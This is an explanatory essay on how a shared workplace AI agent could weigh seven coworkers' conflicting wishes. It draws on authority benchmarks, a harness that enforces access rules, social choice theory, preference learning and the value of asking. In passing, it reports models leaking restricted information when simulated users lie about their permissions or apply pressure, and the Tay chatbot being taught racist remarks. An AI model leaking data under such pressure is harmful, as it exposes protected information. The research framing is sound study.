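Trouble choosing between people may not explain the fall for every model. As a control, the researchers reran the conflict scenarios on four models with only the top-ranked people's requests, one at a time. Qwen3-30B rose from 60% to 71%, slightly above its score when requests agreed, so the competing requests were probably the problem. GPT-5.2 stayed at about 77%, well below the 88% it reached when requests agreed, which suggests that the requests in those scenarios were harder to carry out.

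In another control, the researchers gave the most junior job title the highest authority level and told the models that authority follows ownership of the task, not title. Three of the four models did as well as before. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 dropped from 70.3% to 63.6%, so it seems to have relied partly on titles even when told not to. This control doesn't test how models treat status when nobody has told them who is in charge.

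The meeting task gives the authority view some unexpected support. The best model, GLM-5.3, arranged a valid meeting in 80% of cases. With four older models, Yang and colleagues also had a single organizer speak for everybody, and success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Serving one spokesperson is apparently much easier for an agent than serving several. However, the organizer had all the participants' calendars and answered from them faithfully, whereas a director who speaks for a team may not know what its members want.

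Muses-Bench tests whether models obey a stated order of authority, not whether they can infer one or infer what people want. Every coworker in the instruction task makes an explicit request and has a number for their authority, and Yang and colleagues leave general preference aggregation to future work. In the team of seven, nobody has a number and four people haven't asked for anything, so a model that scores 100% on the benchmark could still misread the director's 👍.

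### Enforcing priorities outside the model

Giving the models more information did not consistently reduce the remaining errors. When Yang and colleagues added a register of everyone's identity, role and authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B improved by 7 points, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 got 6 points worse, and the other two models showed no clear change.

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, move much of the job out of the model. A harness is the software around a model that decides what the model sees and what happens to its output. Fan and colleagues reason that the system knows who outranks whom before the model writes a word, so there's no need to leave it to the model's judgment. Their harness works in four steps:

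1. The Gatekeeper, which is ordinary code, looks up what each person may see and what authority they have.
2. The Mediator, which is a call to the model, receives the priorities as fixed facts and plans a response for each person. If someone at level 10 wants a letter to end with "Yours sincerely" and someone at level 4 wants "Best regards", it follows level 10. If another person at level 4 wants three bullet points, it keeps those, because they don't conflict with anything.
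3. The Workers, which are separate calls to the model, write one response each. A Worker sees one person's request and the plan for that person, so other people's messages can't sway it.
4. The ComplianceChecker, again ordinary code, inspects the results. It replaces any response that contains restricted text with a refusal, and sends back responses that break a checkable condition for revision.

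The model still judges which requests are incompatible, but it can't promote the engineer above the director.

Fan and colleagues compared the harness with the benchmark's ordinary setup on four models. The conflict columns below show accuracy on requests from the highest-ranked people. The access columns show how often people received information they were authorized to have.

| Model | Conflict, ordinary setup | Conflict, with harness | Access, ordinary setup | Access, with harness |
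| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87% | 97% | 60% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 85% | 96% | 72% | 99% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 58% | 92% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 31% | 78% | 26% | 59% |

With the harness, none of the four models leaked restricted information to anyone unauthorized, even when simulated users lied about their permissions or applied pressure. The test counted a leak when a listed string appeared in a response, and the harness blocks those same strings, so a paraphrased secret could still get through.

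The instruction task has a similar overlap, since the harness checks its drafts with the same programs the benchmark uses for grading. That explains only a small part of the gain. Under conflict, revision added 3 to 7 points, while GPT-4.1-nano had already gone from 31% to 72% before any revision. Most of the improvement seems to come from planning the priorities first and writing for one person at a time.

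The results also fit an embedded agent least well here, because the harness writes a separate response for each person, whereas the team of seven needs one report that everybody reads. The Mediator's plan would carry over to a shared report, but the isolation of the Workers mostly wouldn't. Fan and colleagues also found that the harness used about five times as many tokens as the ordinary setup in the access task, though it finished slightly sooner because the Workers run in parallel.

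The high scores under conflict also apply only to the highest-ranked users. Averaged over all users, accuracy under conflict was between 14% and 18% with the harness, because the rules often required it to reject what lower-ranked users wanted. The harness still raised that average for every model by accommodating compatible requests from lower-ranked users. The users were simulated, and their authority was always explicit. Real teams have plenty of ambiguous delegation and informal authority, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge synthetic profiles don't capture well.

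### Whose decision is the status report?

For the team of seven, the answer depends on whether the director has authority over status reports. If so, and the director has chosen daily posts, the agent should write them. It can still keep the posts short or link to last week's for the five who mildly prefer the digest, since neither conflicts with the decision. The engineer also gets the format they prefer, but only because the director wants it too. If the engineer had instead argued for the digest, with five times as many messages, the agent should still write daily posts.

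If the project coordinator is in charge of the reports, the agent should write the digest. On a strict reading of precedence, this holds even if the director outranks the coordinator in everything else and cares much more about the reports. The director could presumably reclaim the decision, and would then answer for it openly.

The example is less clear-cut than either of these. The agent has seen three cues from the director in favour of daily posts, but these may not be decisions. An agent that follows authority properly would record that the director seems to like daily posts, and would wait for the director to decide before treating the matter as settled. If nobody owns status reports, subject authority gives no answer. The agent could fall back on the director's seniority, but most of the good arguments for authority don't justify deferring to seniority alone.

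### Does the agent entrench the people already in charge?

Yang and colleagues object to their own benchmark on the grounds that an assistant that encodes seniority alone may reinforce an organization's existing differences in power. The danger is greater with an embedded agent than in an ordinary hierarchy, where people soon stop following a senior person's passing remarks. When a director mentions disliking long reports, people remember for two weeks and then return to the length that suits the work. An agent that saves the remark in shared memory can apply it to every report for months. The director ends up controlling details they never meant to control, and colleagues may be reluctant to complain in a channel that the director reads.

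They reply that the fixed hierarchy is a test setting, which they don't recommend for real workplaces. In real workplaces, they argue, authority should come from an explicit, auditable policy based on ownership, delegation or consent, and users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

That is a good answer to ranking by seniority, but it is weaker where senior people write the policy, as they usually do. A director could write a policy that the director decides everything, and it would be explicit and easy to audit but no fairer than before. Fairness therefore depends a good deal on people being able to contest decisions, which they can't do unless the agent tells them whose wish it followed. If the agent says "This is a weekly digest because the coordinator chose one" instead of "The team prefers a weekly digest", the director knows whom to argue with.

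An explicit policy also won't cover most of what an embedded agent has to work out. Companies make particular people responsible for releases, budgets and salary files, but they rarely specify who decides how long a status post should be, what tone it should take or whether it may include a joke. The agent relies most heavily on ambient cues for these decisions.

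## The case for counting every coworker

Few companies give anyone the authority to decide whether a status post may include a joke, but the decision affects everyone who reads the posts. People who favour counting everyone therefore treat each affected coworker as a principal and want the agent to combine all their wishes by a fair rule.

Supporters of counting every coworker can argue, first, that whenever the agent combines several people's wishes into one report, it gives each person some weight, even if nobody chose the weights. An agent that reads the channel without adjusting for who wrote each message gives the outspoken engineer half the say, and no team would accept that if someone proposed it in a meeting. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that when companies train models, a method that merges conflicting judgments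 into one score settles the trade-offs between people but hides how it settled them. If the team chooses a rule openly, people can at least argue about it.

The director may answer to the client, but the other five also write and read the updates, and they know better than the director how a daily post affects their mornings. Each decision of this kind is trivial, but an embedded agent makes hundreds of them, and if it overlooks the same four people each time, they end up working in a way that suits everyone else.

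### Five rules and one status report

Social choice theory is the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. It offers many aggregation rules, and five of them matter most here:

- Majority picks the option that more people prefer.
- Borda count scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others.
- Highest total adds up what each option is worth to each person, $\sum_i u_i(a)$, where $u_i(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to person $i$.
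- Least misery looks only at whoever does worst under each option, $\min_i u_i(a)$, and picks the option where that person does best.
- The Nash product multiplies the values, $\prod_i u_i(a)$. One very low value drags down the whole product, so the rule favours options that leave nobody far behind.

In the running example, the director and the engineer value daily posts at 4 and the digest at 0, while each of the other five values daily posts at 1 and the digest at 2.

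| Rule | Daily posts | Weekly digest | Choice |
| :-- | --: | --: | :-- |
| Majority | 2 people | 5 people | Digest |
| Borda count | 29% | 71% | Digest |
| Highest total | 13 | 10 | Daily posts |
| Least misery | 1 | 0 | Daily posts |
| Nash product, with 1 added to every value | 800 | 243 | Daily posts |

(The product needs the extra 1 because a single zero would otherwise wipe out everyone else's values.)

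The digest wins if the rule counts only how many people prefer each option. If the rule also weighs how strongly they prefer it, daily posts win, because the two people who want them gain 4 points each and the other five lose only 1 point each. Least misery protects the director and the loudest engineer here, though it may sound like a rule for the weak, because those two would get nothing from the digest.

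Ordinary people seem to prefer the Nash product to the total when judging compromises. In Moore, Choi and Levine's *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), American adults chose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that affected three equal groups. One proposal might be worth 1, 101 and 101 to the groups, and another 51 to each. The first has the higher total, 203 against 153, but the second has a far higher product. When the two rules favored different proposals, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the total. With charts, between 67% and 76% matched the product. But in three existing datasets of value judgments, Moore and colleagues found that the rules gave different results in only about 15%, 1% and 0.7% of cases.

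### One agent and many payoffs

To apply any of the five rules, an embedded agent needs to know what people want, and it has to infer that from what they do. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) models this problem. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot helps one person, and only that person knows their payoffs, meaning how much each outcome is worth to them. The robot learns the payoffs from the person's actions and tries to maximize them, so the two have the same goal. A multi-principal assistance game has one robot and $N$ people with different payoffs. The robot tries to maximize a combination of everyone's payoffs, usually the sum, while each person still wants the best result for themselves.

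The researchers study a simple version called the bandit apprentice game, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. It works as follows:

1. There are several arms to pull. Each person knows what every arm is worth to them, and each person's values add up to 1.
2. In each round, the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets one person pull.
3. The robot sees which arm the person pulled, but not how much they gained.
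4. The robot tries to keep the average payoff across all the people as high as possible over the whole game.

If a robot serves one person who always picks their favourite, it can watch once and copy. When it serves several people, it can still choose badly however long it watches. Suppose three arms are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. Each person pulls their own favourite, which is worth 0.6 in total. The middle arm is worth 0.8 in total, but neither person ever pulls it, so the robot never learns that it's the best choice and loses 0.2 every round by copying either of them.

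The same could happen in the team of seven. If two people always ask for daily posts and the rest for a digest, the agent has no evidence about a post every Tuesday and Thursday, which might suit everyone fairly well. To fix this, Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before. People then move on to their second and third choices, and the robot learns those too. An embedded agent can't easily learn them by watching a channel, since nobody reacts to a format the team has never tried.

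### Reasons to mislead the agent

So far everyone has acted honestly, but someone who knows an agent is learning from the channel may act differently to influence what the agent learns. Suppose the agent averages the length of sample reports from all seven people. Six write two pages, and the seventh wants three. The seventh person's best move is to write nine pages, because the seven reports then total 21 pages and average three.

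Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, show that a common method of learning from demonstrations has this weakness. They wrote a program that finds the misleading demonstration that most benefits the person giving it. In a small grid world, the program found one very quickly, and the person following it acted as if they liked some things more than they did.

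A better-designed rule can't remove the problem altogether. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if a rule always gives a definite answer and can produce three or more outcomes, then either one person dictates the result or someone's best choice will sometimes depend on what others do, so acting on their true preferences won't always be the best strategy. In 1978 he extended the result to rules that use chance. The only such rules that avoid the problem are random mixtures of rules that choose between two outcomes and rules that let one person decide alone.

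Majority voting between daily posts and the digest is safe from strategic voting, because with only two outcomes nobody gains by voting against their own preference. Picking the option with the highest total isn't safe even with two outcomes. If two of the five exaggerate by claiming to value the digest at 4 and daily posts at 0, the digest wins 14 to 11.

With more options, the team could draw one member's name at random and follow that person's wish. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, called random dictatorship, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as its main example of a rule that rewards honesty. The same paper describes a partial defence from other researchers, Median-of-MLEs, which uses a median of separate estimates instead of an average. In the sample reports example, the median stays at two pages however much the seventh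 person writes.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest another way out, which is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. They call a setting collegial if people earn enough of the total reward through their own work. Each person then wants to maximize

$$\beta \cdot R_i(\text{own action}) + R_i(\text{agent's action})$$

where $R_i$ is the payoff to person $i$, and $\beta$ is how much their own action matters compared with the agent's. (This is a different $\beta$ from the one that measures how closely choices follow values.) Suppose payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to $M$. A misleading action costs the person at least 1 point, multiplied by $\beta$, and can gain them at most $M$ points from the agent. So if $\beta$ is greater than $M$, lying never pays.

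Even a smaller $\beta$ reduces the incentive to lie. When three voters choose among three options and the most popular one wins, a third of possible preferences give a voter some reason to lie if the vote has no direct consequences. That share falls to a ninth if the voter's own choice matters as much as the result.

This is a good reason for an embedded agent to trust work more than reactions. A 👍 takes the engineer no effort, so six months of writing a daily update by hand before the agent arrived is much better evidence. Unfortunately, that evidence stops when the agent takes over the work. With payoffs of up to 4 points a week, the team would also have to write its own reports for more than four years to guarantee honesty about an agent that will write them for one year. People may well be honest much sooner, since the guarantee covers the worst case.

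Fickinger and colleagues also discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to make racist remarks on Twitter in 2016. They argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where people are penalized for such remarks. That is encouraging for workplace agents, but penalties help only if they fall on dishonest signals, and people can also be penalized for honest disagreement in a channel that the director reads.

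### Why pooled preferences become a Borda count

Most chat models are trained on an aggregate of people's preferences before they join a team. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns a score for each answer, and the company trains the chat model to produce answers with high scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people disagree and the reward model doesn't know who made which choice, the reward model ranks the answers by Borda count.

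The reward model gives option $a$ a score $s(a)$ and predicts that people will choose $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(s(a) - s(b))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Training finds the scores that make people's actual choices most likely. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which runs roughly like this:

1. At the best-fitting scores, a small change in any one score can't improve the fit. Setting the derivative for $s(a)$ to zero gives

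$$\sum_b \sigma(s(a) - s(b)) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who choose $a$ over $b$, and an option counts as winning half the time against itself.

2. The right-hand side adds up how often $a$ really wins, so it ranks the options by Borda count.
3. The left-hand side adds up how often the model expects $a$ to win. It is the same function for every option, and it rises as $s(a)$ rises.
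4. The two sides are equal, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score, and the reverse.

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate score for each option. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly, but the result shows the method's general tendency.

Borda count ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each person's value for an option with that option's percentile among the person's own values. The director's preference of 4 to 0 therefore counts the same as someone else's preference of 2 to 1. With only two options, Borda count agrees with majority vote, so a reward model trained on the team's choices would pick the digest. It would pick the digest whether the director valued daily posts at 4 or at 40, because the team's choices would be the same. Siththaranjan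 and colleagues also prove that, in general, no one can tell from comparisons alone which option has the highest average value.

Their example is a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need them. The researchers add that the opposite policy is also dangerous, since an agent that follows whoever feels most strongly may serve extremists.

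They propose that the reward model should estimate a range of scores for each option. In one version, it learns a mean and a variance, and a large variance suggests that people disagree or are judging by different standards. They tested this on a dataset in which some people had judged answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless they were. In models trained on one kind of judgment, the answers explained 89% or 77% of the variation in scores. In a model trained on both kinds, this fell to 53%, so the method detected the conflict without being given any information about it.

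They then ranked answers by the bottom 1% of the estimated range instead of the average. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. The best model using the bottom-1% ranking did so on 13%, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. A shared agent could use the same idea to detect that status reports divide the team. The estimated range still wouldn't show who disagrees with whom, and ranking by the bottom of it is close to choosing least misery.

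### How much a team could lose

In the running example, a method that picks the digest gives the team a total of 10 when 13 was available, so the best total is 1.3 times the actual one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the worst possible value of this ratio a method's distortion. They describe RLHF as fitting the preferences of a "mythical" user who stands in for everyone, and ask how badly that can serve the real users on average.

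Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose one person in five values option A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other four value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. People almost always choose the option they value more when the difference is large, but only about 62% of the time when it is 0.1. A then wins about half of its comparisons against each rival, and the rivals split evenly with one another. The comparisons therefore don't distinguish A from its rivals, although its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

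Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

for large sets of options, where $\beta$ measures how closely people's choices follow their values, which run from 0 to 1. At $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.5, so in the worst case people get 40% of the average value they could have had. Borda count does worse. Its distortion is at most the square of that figure, about 6.4 at $\beta = 5$, and for large $\beta$ it is at least about twice the unavoidable minimum.

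Because RLHF also keeps the trained model close to the original one, its distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. That result depends on people comparing answers that the original model would rarely give. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a result from Oko and colleagues in which distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$ if the compared answers come from the original model and the training caps extreme scores.

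A method called Nash learning from human feedback has the best possible guarantee. It looks for an answer, or a random mix of answers, that no alternative would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. But it still can't account for how strongly people feel, so if all seven coworkers chose according to their preferences, it would pick the digest.

These are worst cases, and losses on real data can be much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people and simulated one comparison per person. When Nash learning served one mix of coffees to everyone, the worst-served group would have got 28% more value from its own best mix. That gap was 8% with a method that took account of each person's groups, such as age and coffee expertise. It was 12% when coffees were served at random, so the worst-served group did better with random coffee than with a mix chosen for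 the whole population. An embedded agent can tailor its work to groups in this way when coworkers don't need the same version, for example by sending the director a daily note and everyone else a digest, but not when the team must have one report.

More information per person also helps. With only one comparison per person, an agent can't distinguish a team that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell the two apart, under certain conditions, and that the time people take to choose may show how strongly they feel.

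### Can an agent compare how much people care?

The highest-total rule picks daily posts because it counts the director's 4 as twice a colleague's 2. But nobody can directly measure how strongly either person feels. The director may use stronger language, and the colleague may tend to understate problems.

One response is to put everyone on the same scale, but two methods that both look neutral can give opposite answers. Fickinger and colleagues make each person's values add up to 1 in the bandit game. In the team of seven, the director's values become 1 and 0, and each of the five has one third and two thirds. Daily posts still win, by 3.67 to 3.33. Another common method sets each person's favourite at 1 and their least favourite at 0. Everyone's preference then has the same strength, so the total becomes a majority vote and the digest wins by 5 to 2.

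Moore and colleagues note that such comparisons are hard to justify in advance, although the economist John Harsanyi argued that we need them. Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both asked what people would choose if they didn't know whose place they would occupy. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the seven would expect about 1.9 points from daily posts and 1.4 from the digest. Harsanyi used this reasoning to argue for maximizing the total. Rawls would compare the worst places, which are worth 1 point with daily posts and 0 with the digest. Both approaches favor daily posts for this team, but only if everyone's points are on the same scale.

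In practice, coworkers compare how strongly they feel all the time. People say "I don't mind, but it clearly matters to you", and they are often right. An agent can reasonably use similar evidence, such as the extra work someone takes on to get their way. It should be more careful about tone, and if the result depends on the scale used to compare preferences, it shouldn't claim to know who cares more.

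### An average that nobody holds

Suppose the team adds a third option, a post every Tuesday and Thursday. The director and the engineer each value it at 3, and the other five each value it at 1.5. Its total is 13.5, higher than that of either original option, and it also wins under the least-misery rule. Yet it is nobody's favourite, so it seems odd to say that the team wants posts on Tuesdays and Thursdays.

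It may still be the right choice. People often accept a compromise none of them would have chosen alone, and this one gives everybody most of what they could have had. But averaging doesn't always produce a compromise. If half the team wants a formal report and half a chatty one, a report that switches between the two may please nobody. Borda count has a related tendency to favour options that many people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this tendency to models that feel like "the safe average".

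So an agent can call such a result the best choice for the team if it names the rule it used. Saying that the team wants this result would be a false claim about the people on it. The agent's note in shared memory should include both the compromise and the preferences behind it, so that the team can reconsider when somebody joins or leaves.

### Does Arrow's theorem rule this out?

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that people often cite against the whole idea of a fair rule. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule has to turn any set of individual rankings into one group ranking. Arrow showed that the rule can't meet all of these conditions:

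- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting can fail to produce a group ranking because the majority's preferences can form a cycle. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

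Borda count always produces a ranking, but it breaks the second condition. For example, the engineer could propose two more options, a daily post at six in the morning and a daily post entirely in capitals. Everyone prefers the ordinary daily post to the early one, and the early one to the one in capitals. The director and the engineer still put the digest last, and the other five still put it first. If each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, the digest gets 15 points and the ordinary daily post gets 16. The engineer has changed the winner by adding two worse versions of the daily post, although nobody has changed their mind about the ordinary daily post and the digest. Halpern and colleagues warn that reward models have a similar weakness, because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer.

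Pooling can violate even the unanimity condition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that this can happen when the reward model must score answers from a fixed set of features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that later researchers found a way to prevent this by reweighting the training.

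Defenders of counting everyone have good replies to Arrow. Many team decisions are between two options, and majority voting then meets all three conditions. Arrow's theorem also covers only rules that use rankings. An agent that can compare strengths of preference has more information, though it then faces the problems of scale and exaggeration. The theorem applies to the other views too. Always following the director meets the first two conditions only by violating the third. Arrow's result is a reason to expect any rule to give bad results sometimes, and to let people challenge the outcome when it does.

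### Preferences and expertise

Counting everyone looks wrong when one coworker knows more than the others. If six people want to release the software today and the on-call engineer has found a fault that would delete customer data, the agent shouldn't report a six-to-one majority. It also shouldn't let a majority overrule the payroll administrator about who may open the salary file.

The usual reply is to separate what people want from what is true or permitted. All seven want a release that doesn't delete data, and the on-call engineer knows that this one would. The agent should treat that as information about the options, then ask what people want given that information. Rules about confidential files also limit the options before the agent weighs anyone's preferences. Among the remaining options, the engineer's knowledge of servers is no reason to give their preferences about status reports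 extra weight.

This works well when the expert can state the relevant fact, but less well when the expertise is judgment that is hard to explain, such as an experienced editor's sense that a report will confuse the client. Counting everyone equally would lose much of that judgment. The team could give the editor more weight on questions of clarity, but somebody would have to decide how much weight, and on which questions.

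The same difficulty affects the choice of rule. The majority rule gives this team a digest, the highest-total rule gives it daily posts, and there are good arguments for both. An agent that can choose the rule after estimating everyone's preferences can therefore, in effect, choose the outcome.

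## The case for asking, and for rules the team has agreed

Even an agent that knew exactly how much each of the seven coworkers valued each format would have to choose an aggregation rule before it could say which format the team wants. People who favour asking think the agent shouldn't make that choice. In their view, when it finds a real disagreement, it should report that the team is split and ask, or apply a rule the team adopted beforehand.

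The simplest reason is honesty. "Two of you want daily posts, one wants a digest, and four haven't said" is a much safer claim than "The team prefers daily posts," which is doubtful on any reading of the cues. The first version also lets readers see what is missing.

Asking can also turn up better options. A coworker who is asked can suggest posting every Tuesday and Thursday, which an agent wouldn't discover just by watching. The five who prefer the digest would probably accept daily posts more willingly after losing an argument about them than after learning that an agent had counted the engineer's emoji.

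This view applies to disagreements, so the agent can still infer what the team wants in many other cases. For example, it can keep guessing how to use bullet points if nobody minds how it does so.

### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should meet standards that suit its role and that its stakeholders have negotiated. The paper opposes the common aim of maximizing a sum of preferences. In its account, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to someone.

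Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most people say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. That result measures enjoyment, which doesn't settle whether the model should generate the stories, and the paper suggests that copyright holders might deserve a veto. Similarly, five coworkers who would enjoy fewer status posts might all agree, if asked what the posts are for, that a client must hear about a delay within a day.

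For a general-purpose assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants, or assume that a preference in one setting applies in another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without taking a position on which is best. It also respects the values behind a request and the interests of other people. An agent that silently added up the team's points and announced a winner would fall short of this ideal, even if it added correctly.

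Harsanyi's theorem is a serious argument for the other side. Under the theorem, an AI system must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities if the system and every person obey the axioms of expected utility theory, everyone holds the same beliefs, and the system prefers whatever everybody prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the premises. They argue that rational people can find two options incomparable, and that comparing how much different people care requires a moral justification that utility theory doesn't supply. Even if one accepts the theorem, it doesn't determine the weights, and a team could reasonably insist on setting them itself.

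Agreed standards are also easier to work with. An agent has to learn a limited set of rules instead of everybody's preferences about everything, and coworkers need to agree only on general requirements. For the team of seven, a rule might read:

- If someone is responsible for a decision, follow that person.
- Otherwise, put the options to a vote, and let the majority decide unless someone explains why they couldn't do their job under the result.
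- Say in the report which rule produced the format, and reopen the question if two people ask.

For cases where people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a system could follow norms people would hypothetically agree to, and that people can often run separate systems without harming one another. Neither answer helps this team much. An agent that works out what seven people would have agreed to is back to inferring, and separate systems won't produce the one report the team needs. Hypothetical agreement seems better suited to filling gaps in a rule that already exists. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are writing about whole societies, and seven people who meet every Tuesday are much more likely to reach an actual agreement.

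### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that asks about everything is useless, so it needs a way to tell which questions are worth asking. The standard tool is the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. An agent that acts without asking can expect

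$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

- $\theta$ (theta) is something the user might really want.
- $b(\theta)$ is the probability the agent gives to it.
- $a$ is an action the agent could take.
- $U(\theta, a)$ is how good that action would be if the user wanted $\theta$.

So the agent works out how well each action would do on average and takes the best one. It then imagines each answer $y$ that a question $q$ might get, updates its beliefs to $b_y$, and repeats the calculation. The question's value is the average improvement:

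$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the chance of each answer. The agent should ask when the value is greater than the loss caused by the interruption. When an answer is certain to reveal the truth, the value equals the expected loss from guessing.

Here is how that works for the team of seven, on four assumptions:

- The wrong format wastes 30 minutes a week, added up across the team.
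- A poll takes two minutes from each person, or 14 minutes in all.
- Everyone answers honestly, and the answers settle which format is right.
- Without a poll, the agent would write daily posts. It is 60% sure of that choice if it counts each person once, and 92% sure if it counts every cue.

The expected loss is the chance of being wrong, times 30 minutes, times the number of weeks the format will last.

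| The format lasts | Expected loss at 60% sure | Expected loss at 92% sure | Cost of asking |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| 1 week | 12 minutes | 2 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 4 weeks | 48 minutes | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 26 weeks | 312 minutes | 62 minutes | 14 minutes |

Both agents should ask about a format that will last half a year, but not about one that will last a week. For durations in between, the agent that counted every cue often fails to ask when it should. Overcounting the engineer's reactions therefore biases the agent's guess and also makes the agent too confident to check it.

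Duration matters because it raises the stakes. Many agents ask until their confidence passes a fixed threshold, whatever the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested their method against such thresholds and other approaches on tasks that included guessing an animal, worth 1 point, and diagnosing an illness, worth 10. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it used the language model's own probabilities, so a model that is overconfident about what its team wants would still ask too rarely.

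The third assumption leaves out the hardest part, which is how to decide when people disagree. If the team votes five to two for the digest, it still hasn't said whether the number of votes or the strength of feeling should decide. It may be better to ask the team which rule to use. A 15-minute discussion among seven people takes 105 minutes of their combined time, as much as seven and a half polls, so a rule that makes eight later polls unnecessary saves time overall.

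### Questions tire people

Workers who share a channel with an agent complain about interruptions, and a poll that would be worthwhile on its own may not be worthwhile as the fifth of the morning. The usual response is to penalize the agent adequately for taking up people's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how often an agent may interrupt and adds two penalties to each question, one for how hard it is to read and one for how avoidable it is. The second penalty is $1 - v/10$, where $v$ is a score for how useful the answer is likely to be, so a question that scores 9 adds a penalty of 0.1 and one that scores 2 adds 0.8.

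Often the agent can find the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person's attention. Each can search old records, ask, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose there's a 50% chance that an old thread records how the team settled status reports, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding the thread if it exists. The first search then has a 25% chance of success. Each failure makes it less likely that the thread exists, so the second search has a 17% chance and the third only 10%. At some point, asking becomes a better choice than searching again.

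Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because it can carry on while the person answers. It can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds it first. The notification will still have distracted the person, but they won't have to spend time replying. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took account of how questions delay one another cut total costs by between 18% and 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask. The study has one person answering many agents, whereas a team channel has one agent and many people, but a director whom everybody needs is in much the same position as the person in the study.

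Discouraging an agent from taking up people's time can distort whom it consults. *LHAW* (2026) varied how highly Claude Sonnet 4.5 should value its user's time. The model gained more from each question when the user was an executive rather than a supervisor, but its completion score was lower, at 56% against 64.9%. An embedded agent that valued people's time by rank would probably ask junior staff and guess what the director wants, even when the director's answer would settle the matter.

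### Drawing out quieter members

A question to the whole channel may get answers only from the people who already post the most. Can an agent get the others to contribute?

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The researchers divided 30 facts among the members so that each person's facts favoured the second-best city, and only a group that pooled them could see which was best. Some groups had no help, some saw a message encouraging everyone to share, and some had a human facilitator. The rest had GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

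Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more facts than groups without help. In 61% of groups with GPT-4o, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 47% of groups with a human facilitator and 39% of groups without help. Calling on people probably explains some of this, since 68% of GPT-4o's messages addressed a member directly, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. Some participants welcomed being prompted, but others found it annoying, and one felt pressured and singled out.

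The decisions didn't improve. Only 23% of GPT-4o's groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of the groups without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If GPT-4o's groups had added up the pros and cons they mentioned, 63% would have chosen it. But these results are still fairly encouraging for an agent that has to learn what people prefer, because getting them to speak is a large part of that task.

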